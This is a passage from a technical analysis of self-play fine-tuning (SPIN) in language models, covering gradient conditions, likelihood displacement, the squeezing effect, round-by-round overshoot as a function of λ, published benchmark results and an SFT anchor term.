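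This premise holds only partly in self-play, where the target and the model's own response share formatting, common words and phrases from the prompt but seldom differ by only one word. The target also tends to have an advantage at first, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients than likely ones, and the generated response consists of tokens that were likely enough for the model to write. A longer generated response can reverse this advantage, because a response's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. Training can also reverse it by making the generated response's tokens less likely, which increases their gradients.

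Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, observed such a reversal in ordinary DPO. When they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, |g|² − g·g' started positive and later turned negative, and the preferred response's log-likelihood rose slowly and then declined. They also stress the role of initial probabilities, which in their formula scale the size of each change in probability, while the similarity of the gradients sets its direction. This scaling factor drops out when changes are measured in log-likelihood, so the starting probability then matters only through its effect on the gradients.

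### Why shared parameters are necessary

Suppose a model stored a separate logit for every complete response to a prompt and turned these logits into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates and normalises them. The gradient of log p(y|x) would then have the entry 1 − p(y|x) for y itself and −p(z|x) for every other response z. When we subtract g' from g, the probabilities cancel. The step raises the target's logit by ηw, lowers the generated response's logit by the same amount and leaves every other logit alone. The target's log-likelihood changes by

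$$\Delta\log p(y\mid x)\approx\eta w\,\big(1-p(y\mid x)+p(y'\mid x)\big)$$

which is always positive. With one pair per prompt and two different responses, the target cannot fall this way. Reward collapse on such data therefore requires responses to interfere with each other through shared parameters, as they do in any real language model.

The interference can also come from other pairs. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim and colleagues prove that a response gains probability in one step if it wins its comparisons more often than the model predicts. Under this theorem, a SPIN target would always gain probability because it wins every comparison, but the theorem leaves out the influence of one response's gradient on another. In an experiment with a single pair, the preferred response gained probability and the dispreferred one lost it.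 A response similar in meaning to the preferred one also gained probability, although it was not in the training data. When they took one step on a whole dataset of pairs, many preferred responses lost probability, which they attribute partly to correlations in meaning between responses.

With N pairs in a batch, the probability of target i changes in proportion to the average of w_j g_i·(g_j − g'_j) over all pairs j. Pair i contributes only one term, so checking the gradient condition on each pair separately can miss a fall caused by the other pairs.

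### The first step of a self-play round

SPIN samples each dispreferred response from the model it is about to train, which changes the gradient condition at the start of a round. The argument below is derived from the loss, not from experiments.

The gradient of a sample's log-likelihood averages to zero if the sample comes from the current model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]=\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

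For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, sampling the first gives a gradient of (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) with respect to the logits. Sampling the second gives (−0.6, 0.7, −0.1), and sampling the third gives (−0.6, −0.3, 0.9). The three gradients, weighted by their tokens' probabilities, add up to zero.

At the first step of a round, every margin is zero, so every pair has the same weight, λ/2. The expected step is then

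$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta]=\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g-g']=\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[g]$$

SFT moves the model in the direction of the average of g over the targets. In expectation, the first step of a SPIN round is therefore an SFT step with the learning rate multiplied by λ/2, or 0.05 if λ is 0.1. It raises the average log-likelihood of the targets, however similar the model's responses are to them. For a given target, g·g' is positive for some generated responses and negative for others, and it averages to zero.

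### How the equivalence breaks down

The equivalence holds only for exact samples from the current model, so stored responses qualify only until the first update. In the SPACE experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on 50,000 pairs for two epochs in batches of 64, or about 1,560 steps per round, and every step after the first used responses from an outdated model.

For these stale responses, the average gradient is

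$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_{\theta_t}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Training subtracts this gradient, which pushes the model further from its earlier version. This reinforces any change the model has already made, whether or not that change moved it towards the targets.

We can work out the consequences exactly for a model with one parameter, θ. Each response is a number that the model draws from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The round starts at θ = 0, and the targets come from a normal distribution with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. The gradient of a response's log-likelihood is the response minus θ. The targets' average gradient is therefore 1 − θ, which shrinks to zero as θ approaches 1, where SFT would stop. The stored generated responses have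 mean 0, so their average gradient is −θ. The difference is (1 − θ) − (−θ) = 1 for every θ, so before weighting, the update is as large at θ = 1, where the model matches the targets, as it was at the start.

| Model's mean θ | Average change in target log-likelihood | Average change in generated log-likelihood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.375 | −0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
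| 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | 3 |
| 10 | −40 | −50 | 10 |

The targets gain probability until θ reaches 1 and then lose it, while the gap grows throughout. The movement eventually stops at the minimum of the logistic loss, which depends on λ and in this example is at θ = 1/λ. With λ = 1 the model would match the targets, and with λ = 0.1 it would end up at θ = 10, where the average target has lost 40 nats of log-probability. New generated responses in the next round would change the direction in which training moves θ.

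According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), pushing down dispreferred responses in ordinary DPO makes the model's prediction errors grow rapidly along directions of high curvature, where small parameter changes have large effects. The stale-response push behaves similarly, because near the starting point its strength along each direction is proportional to the distance already moved and to the curvature of the KL divergence.

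The equivalence can also fail at the first step, if the software doesn't sample exactly from the model. Many generation tools lower the temperature, which makes likely tokens more frequent, or exclude unlikely tokens. In the three-token example, always choosing the most likely token gives an average gradient of (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) instead of zero. Training would then push that token down at every such position, regardless of what the targets contain. A limit on response length does less damage, because the average gradient is zero for each sampled token separately. But if the training code adds an end-of-response token to a text that hit the limit, training makes stopping less likely there, even though the model didn't generate that token.

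Pairs from earlier rounds, such as those Chen and colleagues reused, are stale from the start. Suppose the one-parameter model has moved from 0 to 0.8 in its first round. The targets' average gradient is now 0.2. If half the generated responses are new and half are old, the generated responses' average gradient is −0.4. The total push is therefore 0.2 − (−0.4) = 0.6, three times what SFT would apply.

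Three further effects appear in practice:

- **Finite samples.** The generated gradients in a batch of 64 don't cancel exactly. The remaining noise has no systematic direction, but random parameter changes tend to lower the likelihood of text that the model already fits well. A second epoch repeats the same samples and therefore the same errors.
- **Unequal weights.** After the first step, pairs have different margins. Generated responses that have lost little probability get more weight, so their weighted gradients need not average to zero even if the software draws new samples, unless it also resets the reference model.
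- **Adaptive optimisers.** Wang and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. Steps can therefore remain large after the loss has become small, and the average step is no longer exactly proportional to the average gradient.

### Evidence on the derivation

The published runs fit this account but don't establish it. In spin-margin1, the targets' probability rose before falling below its starting point, as in the one-parameter example. The first evaluation in the Phi-3 run came too late to show what happened in the first steps. Wang and colleagues plotted a fall during SPIN's first round. This doesn't contradict the argument, which covers only a single step, but it shows that any initial protection can end well before the round does.

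A rise and then a fall in the target's probability is not enough to identify the cause either. Jian and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary DPO, where the zero-average argument does not apply because the dataset of pairs is fixed.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of stale responses more directly with SPACE, comparing extra epochs on the first round's responses with a second round on newly generated ones. The extra epochs raised benchmark scores at first, but the scores levelled off below those of the second round. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to reusing the same generated responses. The result supports the idea that stale responses limit training, but the experiment did not use SPIN's loss or measure target likelihood.

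Testing this equivalence directly would take fairly little compute. At the start of a round, a trainer could compute the SPIN gradient on a fixed set of targets, with several generated responses per prompt, and measure its cosine similarity to the SFT gradient on the same targets. The similarity should approach 1 as the number of generated responses increases. Repeating the measurement after 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, once with the stored responses and once with new ones, would show how quickly the equivalence breaks down and how much of the change is due to stale responses.

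### The squeezing effect

Researchers had several explanations for falling likelihoods in ordinary DPO before anyone measured the same thing in self-play. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that pushing down an unlikely token moves probability to the token that was already the most likely and lowers the probability of nearly every other token. They call this the "squeezing effect."

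The target's probability can fall while the margin grows because of the softmax. A step that pushes down one token raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own probability, so the most likely of these gets the largest increase. The table below shows a single step of size 1 on three tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After pushing down C | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
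| After pushing down A | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |

Pushing down C halves the probability of B, although the step did not target B. Pushing down A has a much milder effect, and both B and C gain probability. If B belongs to a target response, pushing down C therefore hurts that response, while pushing down A helps it.

The calculation leaves out the upward push on the target. If the target and the generated response have the same preceding text, the two pushes act on the same softmax and the squeezing terms cancel, as they did with independent logits. The effect therefore matters only after the responses diverge, because the model then predicts their tokens from different contexts and the pushes no longer cancel exactly.

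Ren and Sutherland tested the idea on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, using 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the preferred and dispreferred responses, paraphrases of both, unrelated answers and scrambled text. The likelihood of all these responses eventually fell during DPO. They found where the probability went by recording the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The total log-likelihood of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. The top tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that the concentration of probability on them may explain why some models start repeating phrases.

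Two other results support this explanation. Longer SFT before DPO, which makes the model's predictions more concentrated, sped up the decline. Training on both the preferred and dispreferred responses during SFT slowed it, because the dispreferred responses were no longer so unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, ChatGPT and Claude each preferred the responses of the model with the extra SFT data in 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred them in 69% and Claude in 60%, so the benefit appeared only once training began to lower the probability of dispreferred responses.

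The squeezing effect is strongest for unlikely dispreferred responses, but at the start of a SPIN round the generated responses are comparatively likely. Ren and Sutherland simulated both cases in a small classifier with 50 classes. When they pushed down the most likely class, probability moved to the other likely classes and the rest hardly changed. When they pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained probability and all the others lost it, including some that had been fairly likely. They list SPIN among the methods that may reduce squeezing by changing where the dispreferred responses lie in the model's distribution, but they did not track language models training on their own samples, because the samples change with each generation.

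The protection should weaken during a SPIN round, because training keeps pushing down the same stored responses. In spin-margin1, generated responses that began as typical output had become extremely unlikely by the end. The shrinking weight w counteracts this, but perhaps not enough. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already separates well. It finds that although the loss on such a pair is small, DPO's weighting often does not fully suppress the remaining gradient.

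Generating responses more often may not remove every harmful update. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement-learning method that generates new responses at every iteration. It proposes a score for finding tokens whose updates would be harmful before training, which suggests that even recent samples can contain such tokens.

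### Similar embeddings

Earlier explanations attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, the number of training examples, the initial SFT or small differences in wording between responses. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues showed that it can happen with one prompt and one-token responses. They gave models statements to agree or disagree with, applied one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39.

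This seems to conflict with Yuan and colleagues' one-word experiment, in which the preferred response rose. Their theoretical guarantee for single tokens applies only if training changes just the final layer. A language model turns the preceding text into a vector, the hidden embedding, and computes each token's logit as the dot product of that vector with the token's vector, the unembedding. If the hidden embedding can change, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred token's. When the two unembeddings are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the difference may point towards a third token, as "No" minus "Never" can point towards "Yes".

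For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let S be the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions in the preferred response, and S' the corresponding sum for the dispreferred one:

$$\text{CHES}=S\cdot S'-|S|^2$$

This score is the gradient condition with summed embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall. To test it, the team ranked preference pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model separately on each group. On the UltraFeedback dataset, higher-scoring groups produced larger falls for every model tested, while preferred responses gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls, so shared wording, which mattered in the GPT-2 experiment,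 is a poor guide for more varied responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, a recent paper, still relies on the link with similarity. It classes pairs that the model barely distinguishes as noisy and handles them separately.

In high-scoring pairs, the dispreferred response was often longer than the preferred one. Almost all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer dispreferred response adds more positive terms to S·S'. In SPIN, this would make targets more likely to lose probability when the model's own answers are longer than the targets.

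The score's main simplification doesn't hold at the start of a self-play round. The full formula multiplies each dot product between embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's token probabilities. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because they found them to be mostly positive in preference datasets. But when the generated responses are exact samples from the current model, their contributions average to zero, so their coefficients can't be systematically positive. Similar embeddings alone therefore don't predict a fall in the target's probability at the first step. They matter once the responses are stale, because the contributions no longer cancel and similar embeddings make the remaining ones larger.

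### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the dispreferred responses came from the model being trained. They wanted Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred, and a reward model broke ties. The team then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

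The models became less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the other's, and some of the lost probability went to answers that complied. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, caused the same kind of drop. Filtering out the pairs whose two responses were most similar prevented it.

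If both responses are exact samples, the zero-average argument implies that the gradients of the preferred and dispreferred responses add up to zero on average, because together they are two ordinary samples. The average of g − g' is then twice the average of g, so the first step should make the preferred refusals more likely. By the end of training, however, they had become less likely. Using the model's own responses as the dispreferred ones is therefore not enough to protect the preferred ones over a whole run, even if it helps at the beginning.

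A much smaller experiment by Jian and colleagues had a different result. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and trained the model to prefer five correct answers to five incorrect ones. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it. The model's most likely answer, which they had left out of both sets, also gained probability. The preferred and dispreferred answers differed in correctness, which was what the training targeted, whereas most of the refusal pairs contained two versions of the same behaviour.

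SPIN falls between these cases, because its dispreferred responses come from the model and its preferred ones come from a dataset. The closest comparison in the refusal study is a run on "gold" pairs, which were responses written by various other models and labelled by people. In that run, the preferred responses gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. But the dispreferred responses also came from outside the model, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of an external target. SPIN's pairs may become more like the refusal pairs in later rounds, as the model's answers start to resemble the targets.

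## What repeated rounds of self-play do to the error

Each round trains against new responses from the updated model, so if one round moves the model too far in one direction, the next pushes it back. The errors may shrink over successive rounds, or each correction may overshoot by more than the last, depending on λ and on how far each round trains.

### SPIN's theorems

Chen and colleagues proved two theorems about SPIN. One concerns where training can stop. It assumes that ℓ is convex and never increases, with a negative slope at zero, which covers linear, hinge, exponential and logistic losses. It also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces p_data exactly. Under these assumptions:

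- If the current model already matches p_data, it minimises the loss for every λ ≥ 0, so training has nothing to gain by moving it.
- If the current model does not match p_data, there is a value of λ for which it does not minimise the loss, so training can still lower it.

The proof for a model that does not match p_data compares its loss, ℓ(0), with the loss of a model that does. As λ rises from zero, the matching model's loss falls from ℓ(0) at a rate proportional to the sum of the two KL divergences between p_data and the current model. The matching model therefore has the lower loss for a small enough positive λ. The proof shows that a better model exists, but not that a round ends at p_data or that repeated rounds approach it.

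The other theorem gives the exact result of one round. It assumes the logistic loss, training that finds the global minimum of the expected loss, and a language model that can represent the result. Writing p_t for the model at the start of round t, the new model is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The proof starts with two responses, a and b, to the same prompt. The pair with a as the target and b as the generated response occurs with probability p_data(a)p_t(b), and the reverse pair with probability p_data(b)p_t(a). The expected logistic loss is lowest when the margin of a over b equals the log of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The implicit reward that minimizes the loss is therefore log(p_data/p_t) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Dividing this reward by λ gives the change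 in log-likelihood, and hence the formula.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the process naturally converges to p_data, because the update tends to raise the probability of responses the old model makes too unlikely and lower the probability of those it makes too likely. But the update can still overshoot if 1/λ, the exponent that sets its size, is too large.

### The error after each round

The following result is a derivation from the formula above. Let the error e_t(y) be log p_t(y|x) − log p_data(y|x). Taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives

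$$e_{t+1}(y)=\left(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\right)e_t(y)+c_t(x)$$

where c_t(x) keeps the probabilities summing to one. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's error from another's. Each exact round therefore multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two responses by 1 − 1/λ.

The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be above 1/2. If λ is above 1, the model approaches the data from one side, and if λ is exactly 1, it matches the data after one round. If λ is between 1/2 and 1, the model overshoots, but by less each time. Below 1/2, each overshoot is larger than the error it corrects. The factor is 0.8 at λ = 5.0 and −9 at λ = 0.1, the value that Chen and colleagues used in all but their last round.

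Part of this agrees with a result in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, which proves that if λ is at least 1, an exact round reduces the KL divergence from the data to the model to at most (1 − 1/λ) times its previous value. The paper uses this lemma to show that SPIN with the logistic loss converges, but the proof does not extend to λ = 0.1.

The paper also proves that, in a more general self-play game, the players' distance from equilibrium has a bound that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The proof requires a linear loss, bounded rewards and a λ that grows with the planned number of rounds, but SPIN does not bound its rewards. The guarantee is for the average of the models from all rounds, whereas a trainer normally keeps the last one. The average can be close to the data even if the individual models swing from one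 side of it to the other.

### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The data contain A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the initial model gives each a probability of 50%. The table shows the probability of A after each exact round.

| λ | Error factor | Start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.500 | 0.983 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost 1 |
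| 0.5 | −1 | 0.500 | 0.692 | 0.500 | 0.692 |
| 0.6 | −0.67 | 0.500 | 0.663 | 0.556 | 0.628 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.520 | 0.536 | 0.549 |

With λ = 0.1, the first round raises the odds of A from 1 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which gives A and B probabilities of about (0.98, 0.02). The model now writes A far too often, so the next round lowers A's probability so much that the model writes B almost every time. With λ = 5, the model moves to about (0.52, 0.48) in the first round and needs about three rounds to halve its error.

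The overshoot results from minimising the loss. At λ = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.693 for the initial model, 0.691 for a model that matches the data and 0.683 for the model at (0.98, 0.02). At λ = 5, a model that matches the data has a loss of 0.814, higher than the initial model's 0.693. In the first round, the model that matches the data has the lowest loss only at λ = 1.

The first round at λ = 0.1 also meets the definition of reward collapse. The average log-likelihood of the targets falls from −0.69 to −1.64, while that of the generated responses falls further, to −2.04. The average target reward is about −0.09, and the average margin is positive. Each response is the target in some pairs and the generated response in others, and the minimum of the loss makes B so unlikely that the targets' average log-likelihood falls. This can happen without interference through shared parameters.

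With more than two responses, a response can lose most of its probability even when the model already gives it too little. Suppose the data give three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, and the initial model gives each one third. After an exact round at λ = 0.1, the probabilities are about 0.973, 0.027 and 0.000006. The middle response should have risen slightly, to 0.35, but it falls because the update concentrates probability on the response with the highest ratio of p_data to p_t.

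The one-parameter model from the previous section follows the same rule. The target mean is 1, but exact rounds at λ = 0.1 move the model's mean from 0 to 10 and then to −80. In this model, a first exact round raises the average target log-likelihood only if λ is above 1/2.

### Why real runs stop short of the optimum

Real training does not reach the minimum that the theorem describes. Chen and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in rounds 0 and 1 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ in rounds 2 and 3. With two epochs per round and batches of 64, round 0 took about 1,560 steps and each later round about 3,125.

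Stopping each round early has a similar effect to raising λ. If a round moves the log-odds only a fraction s of the way to the optimum, it multiplies the error by 1 − s/λ. At λ = 0.1, the rounds converge if s is below 0.2, and the model matches the data exactly after one round if s is 0.1. In a real model, some responses move faster than others, so the same stopping point can be too early for some and too late for others.

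Raising λ reduces the overshoot more directly. To reach a margin of 5, where the logistic loss is nearly flat, training must widen the gap between the two log-likelihoods by 50 nats at λ = 0.1 but only 1 nat at λ = 5.0. Raising λ to 5.0 in the original experiment's last round therefore moved it from a value at which exact rounds diverge to one at which they converge. The recursion suggests that a larger λ would also be safer in earlier rounds if training ran longer.

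Training longer on the same pairs would not bring a run closer to the theorem's result. The theorem averages over every possible pair, whereas a dataset has one target and usually one generated response per prompt. A large model can separate all of these pairs, as happened in the published logs. The loss then has no minimum, because widening the margins always lowers it. Only the amount of training and what the model shares across prompts limit how far it moves.

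Chen and colleagues tested longer training by continuing round 0 for up to five epochs. Benchmark scores improved mostly in the first two epochs, then stayed fairly level, below what round 1 achieved with new responses. They did not drop suddenly, as they might after an exact round at λ = 0.1. Either five epochs at this learning rate still left the model far from the optimum, or the overshoot did not show up in the benchmark scores.

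A trainer can check for overshoot by choosing two fixed responses to each held-out prompt, such as the target and the initial model's response, and recording the difference between their log-likelihoods after each round. Under the recursion, each round's change in this difference equals the previous round's change times 1 − s/λ, if λ and s stay the same. The trainer can plot each change against the previous one across many prompts. A slope between 0 and 1 suggests steady convergence, and a slope below −1 suggests growing swings. This test is a proposal based on the derivation, and random variation between rounds can also make the slope negative.

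### Whether the training signal vanishes

In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues give a different explanation for SPIN's instability. They argue that as the gap between generated and target responses closes, the loss becomes a constant. Any parameters would then be optimal, and nothing would keep the model near the data. The T-SPIN paper by Wang and colleagues makes the same argument for the case where the two responses are identical.

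The argument holds when the two responses in a pair are identical. Their implicit rewards are then equal for any parameters, so the margin is zero, the loss is log 2 and the gradient is zero. The argument also holds for a linear loss if the two response distributions match, because the average margin is then zero for every model.

The argument fails for SPIN's logistic loss when the two responses are independent samples from the same distribution. Any two responses, a and b, are then equally likely to appear as (a, b) or (b, a). If the margin is m in one order, it is −m in the other. The logistic loss is strictly convex, so Jensen's inequality gives

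$$\frac{\ell(m)+\ell(-m)}{2}\;\ge\;\ell(0)=\log 2$$

with equality only at m = 0. For example, a margin of 1 in one order and −1 in the other gives an average loss of 0.813, compared with 0.693 at zero. The expected loss is therefore lowest only when every pair has a margin of zero. All responses to a prompt must then have changed by the same factor, and since probabilities add up to one, that factor must be 1. The only optimal distribution is the one the model already has.

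Chen and colleagues use the same inequality to prove that a model matching the data minimises the loss. Near the minimum, the expected loss is approximately log 2 plus one eighth of the average squared margin, so training moves the model back if it drifts away.

The disagreement comes from assuming that two samples are identical because their distributions are. In the SPACE paper, Wang and colleagues do this explicitly in a proof about their own method, where they replace the generated response with the target once the distributions match. Two independent responses of 200 tokens will almost never be identical, even if they come from the same distribution. One-word answers often will be identical, but identical pairs contribute no gradient, so the other pairs determine the optimum. In the two-response example, half of all pairs are identical, and the loss still has a single minimum.

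The SPACE paper gives SPIN's loss as the difference of two separate losses. When the distributions match, that difference averages zero for every model, so the argument is correct for this formula but not for the loss that Chen and colleagues defined.

A weaker version of the argument does hold. As the model approaches the data, the useful signal shrinks but the sampling noise does not. In the one-parameter model, the average difference between a target and a generated response equals the remaining distance to the data. In a batch of 64 pairs, this average has a standard error of about 0.18, so the signal is clear at a distance of 1 but smaller than the noise at a distance of 0.1.

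Averaging over 50,000 pairs reduces the standard error to about 0.006, but training to the optimum on those fixed pairs multiplies the chance difference by 1/λ. A model that already matches the data would typically move by about 0.06 at λ = 0.1 and by about 0.001 at λ = 5.0. A small λ therefore amplifies sampling noise as well as the model's remaining error, which is another reason to raise λ late in training.

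### SPIN's gradient norms

The gradient can also vanish because the model separates the pairs too well. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* reports that SPIN's gradient norm started near 10⁴ and quickly fell to about 10⁻⁴. The paper suggests that this collapse can make optimisation unstable.

The size of the fall is consistent with large margins. For a pair's weight, λσ(−margin), to account for a 10⁸-fold fall by itself, the margin has to reach about 19. The spin-margin1 run, which used a different model, reached an average margin of 20.9 on its evaluation data.

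A small gradient norm alone does not show that the model has converged, but the loss distinguishes the two causes. If the generated responses had come to match the targets, the loss would stay near 0.693, with small margins and an accuracy near 50% when no pairs are identical. If the model separates the pairs easily, the loss approaches zero and accuracy approaches 100%. The published logs show the second pattern, so they do not support the idea that SPIN's signal disappears because the model has matched the data.

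### Benchmark scores by round

The table gives SPIN's average benchmark score after each round, for every paper that reports one. The SPIF paper lists scores for each benchmark separately, so the averages in its rows are calculated from those scores.

| Paper | Model | Benchmarks | Start | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Zephyr-7B | 6 | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 | – |
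| SPACE | Mistral-7B | 10 | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| T-SPIN | Zephyr-7B | 10 | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
| T-SPIN | Mistral-7B | 10 | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| SPIF | Qwen3-4B | 4 | 63.24 | 64.00 | 64.43 | 64.78 | – | – |
| SPIF | Mistral-7B | 4 | 63.16 | 64.19 | 64.36 | 64.47 | – | – |
| SPIF | Qwen3-14B | 4 | 72.91 | 72.97 | 73.44 | 73.35 | – | – |

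The papers use different sets of benchmarks, so only the changes within a row are comparable. They also use different starting models. The SPACE and T-SPIN experiments on Mistral-7B began with the base model, while the SPIF experiments used a version that already followed instructions. The two Zephyr models are not equivalent either, since the starting model scored 60.92 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in the original paper and 56.90 in the T-SPIN paper.

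In the original experiment, the gain in average score shrank from 2.66 points in round 0 to 0.19 in round 3. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reaching a limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth from round 2 and multiplied λ by 50 in round 3. Both changes reduce how far the model can move, so the gains would probably be small even if the model were still far from the data. Trends also differed between benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 26.76 to 38.97, while MMLU ended slightly below its starting point.

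In the SPACE paper's run on Mistral-7B, the average score peaked in round 2 and then fell by 0.72 points. About three quarters of that fall came from GSM8K, which dropped from 40.26 to 34.87. In the T-SPIN paper's run on Zephyr-7B, the decline after round 2 was broader. Between rounds 2 and 4, MMLU fell from 57.74 to 53.59, as did several other reasoning and knowledge scores, while IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 14.46 to 22.88.

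SPIN's results can vary considerably between similar runs, as they did in the two runs on the Mistral-7B base model. The starting model scored 37.68 on GSM8K in both papers, but after round 1 it scored 32.85 in the SPACE paper and 39.67 in the T-SPIN paper. This gap of nearly seven points is larger than most of the changes between rounds, so a half-point decline in a single run's average is weak evidence of instability.

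The rising scores on Qwen3-4B are consistent with the later declines because they cover only three rounds. Two of Wang and colleagues' three runs in the table peaked in the third round, and the other peaked in the first. The Qwen3-4B scores are averages over five random seeds, which makes them more reliable than a single run, but no published run shows whether SPIN's scores on that model would have fallen in a fourth round.

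Overshoot could explain a peak followed by a decline if λ stayed low throughout, but so could sampling noise or forgetting. An informative experiment would repeat five rounds with λ at 0.1, 1 and 5, using several seeds and recording the likelihood of held-out target responses. For a fair comparison, it would also have to match how far each setting moves the model in the first round.

Self-play without fixed targets can also stop improving after a few rounds. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) train mathematics models on answers the models labelled themselves. By the third round, average scores had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 45.3 to 50.6 for one with 7 billion. Further rounds raised scores little or lowered them, which Yu and colleagues attribute to noise accumulating in the labels. SPIN takes its preferred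 responses unchanged from the dataset, so this noise cannot directly explain a similar curve in its scores.

Comparisons with SFT also give mixed results. In the original paper, another epoch of SFT lowered Zephyr-7B's average from 58.14 to 57.23, while SPIN raised it. In the T-SPIN paper, SFT on about 200,000 examples raised Zephyr-7B's average to 42.01, while SPIN reached at most 41.14 with 50,000 examples. On Qwen3-4B, SFT reached an average of 64.88, about the same as three rounds of SPIN. These results leave open whether SPIN's extra rounds bring a model closer to the data than SFT does.

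Benchmark scores cannot answer that question, because they can rise while the target reward falls, as they did in SPIN's first round on Mistral-7B. Many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that compare the likelihoods of a few short answers, so the score does not change if all of those answers become less likely by the same factor. The target reward measures the probability of entire chat responses, which can fall sharply without changing which short answer ranks first.

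## Adding a penalty or constraint that holds up the target

An anchor is a term or constraint added to the SPIN loss that depends on the target's own likelihood, so that training corrects a fall in that likelihood. Most anchors come from ordinary preference training, where the reference model usually stays fixed, so some need changes before they suit self-play.

### An SFT term on the target

The simplest anchor adds the SFT loss with a weight γ:

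$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

With the same notation as before (g and g' for the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, w for the pair's weight), one step on one pair changes the target's log-likelihood by

$$\Delta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\eta\big[(w+\gamma)\,|g|^2-w\,g\cdot g'\big]$$

In the two-parameter example, where g = (1, 0) and g' = (2, 1), this equals η(γ − w). The target's probability therefore stops falling when γ reaches w and rises when γ is larger than w. The table gives the changes in multiples of ηw.

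| γ | Target | Generated response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| w | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 1.5w | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
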